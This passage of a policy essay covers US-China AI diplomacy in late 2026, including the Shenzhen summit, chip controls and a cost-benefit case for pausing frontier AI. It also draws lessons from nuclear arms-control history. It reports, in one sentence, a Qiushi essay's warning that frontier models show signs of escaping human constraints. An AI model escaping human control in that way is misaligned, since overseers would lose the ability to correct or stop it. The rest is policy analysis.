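The leaders met again in Shenzhen, China, on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). That day, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

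Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved. If they did, this commitment is more specific than the incident channel, and it is easy to make because few generals want to hand such decisions to a machine. But Xiong's report for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, does not mention it. The two governments may also differ on what they agreed in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks in November still used "artificial intelligence".

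Competition continued throughout these meetings. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Bessent said the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

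### How pressure could work inside China

Chinese citizens cannot easily organize an independent campaign for a pause. Their complaints can still lead to domestic rules when officials share their concern, but rules like those proposed for humanlike chatbots require no agreement with the United States.

Experts and officials probably have more influence on the larger question. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement by AI) could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called this the strongest language on the subject in such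 an authoritative Chinese outlet.

An essay in *Qiushi* makes it safer for Chinese officials and scientists to warn about the danger from AI, though it does not commit the government to anything. Soviet weapons scientists had to argue mostly in private, and Khrushchev rejected their advice in 1961, though some of it later helped change his mind. Chinese AI researchers have more contact with foreign colleagues than Soviet weapons scientists did. Finke notes that leading figures in both countries have signed a statement comparing the danger from AI with that from nuclear war.

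Beijing also benefits from talking about safety while Washington refuses global rules, because the contrast makes the United States look reckless. Khrushchev hoped to make China look reckless in the same way in 1963. The two motives can coexist, so Chinese statements are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept. An offer to let foreigners inspect Chinese data centers would be much stronger evidence.

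Opinion in other countries could also matter. China rejected the 1963 treaty and felt international pressure to test underground, but it kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980, 17 years later. Pressure that took so long to work would be of little use in limiting a fast-moving technology.

### Whether shared danger can outweigh the gains

One objection is that AI is worth far more than atmospheric tests were. Those tests produced military data, most of which the nuclear powers could also get underground. Karpf writes that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. Governments also expect AI to strengthen their armies and cyber defenses, and if a limit seriously slowed frontier development, they would have no alternative like underground testing to preserve those gains.

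Delay could also mean that some people die of diseases that AI would otherwise have helped cure in time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died a few years before scientists found a cure for his illness.

Supporters of a limit reply that a large enough danger outweighs these gains. A government that compared the two would accept a limit if:

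reduction in the chance of catastrophe × loss in a catastrophe > gains given up

Suppose a one-year delay cost a country 10% of a year's economic output, and a catastrophe would destroy 50 years' worth of output. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points (0.1 ÷ 50). Many people who fear AI think the risk is much larger than that, so they can accept the most optimistic forecasts of AI's benefits and still want to slow down.

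How much an American delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe depends on China. If China kept building the same dangerous system in secret, the delay might barely reduce the risk while giving China the lead. The case for a shared limit therefore depends on how well each government can verify the other's compliance. It also requires both governments to believe the danger is real, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed it.

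Finke argues that governments have accepted major sacrifices when they believed the danger was real. Fear of nuclear war made demanding limits possible, but slowly. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and in 1968 many states agreed to unprecedented international inspections. But the first arms agreement after the crisis still let both superpowers keep developing weapons, and they did not agree to eliminate a whole class of missiles, with inspectors on each other's territory, until 1987.

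### Whether nuclear history is a useful guide

Some scholars think the nuclear comparison misleads more than it helps. Hatz summarizes their reasons: AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the work, experts disagree about the danger, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. The first three are serious obstacles to copying the 1963 treaty. That treaty needed no inspectors because evidence of tests crossed borders on its own, and it had no commercial opponents as powerful as today's AI companies.

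Hatz defends a more careful use of the comparison. Nuclear history provides terms for thinking about rivalry, shows which policies are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if AI is not very similar to a bomb. Learning why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international organization control of dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Chinese officials objected to the 1963 test ban for a similar reason, since the three powers had already finished the atmospheric tests they most needed. An AI limit that took effect while American companies were ahead would invite the same objection from China.

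The same researchers contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the superpowers supported once each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what would make their competition stable.
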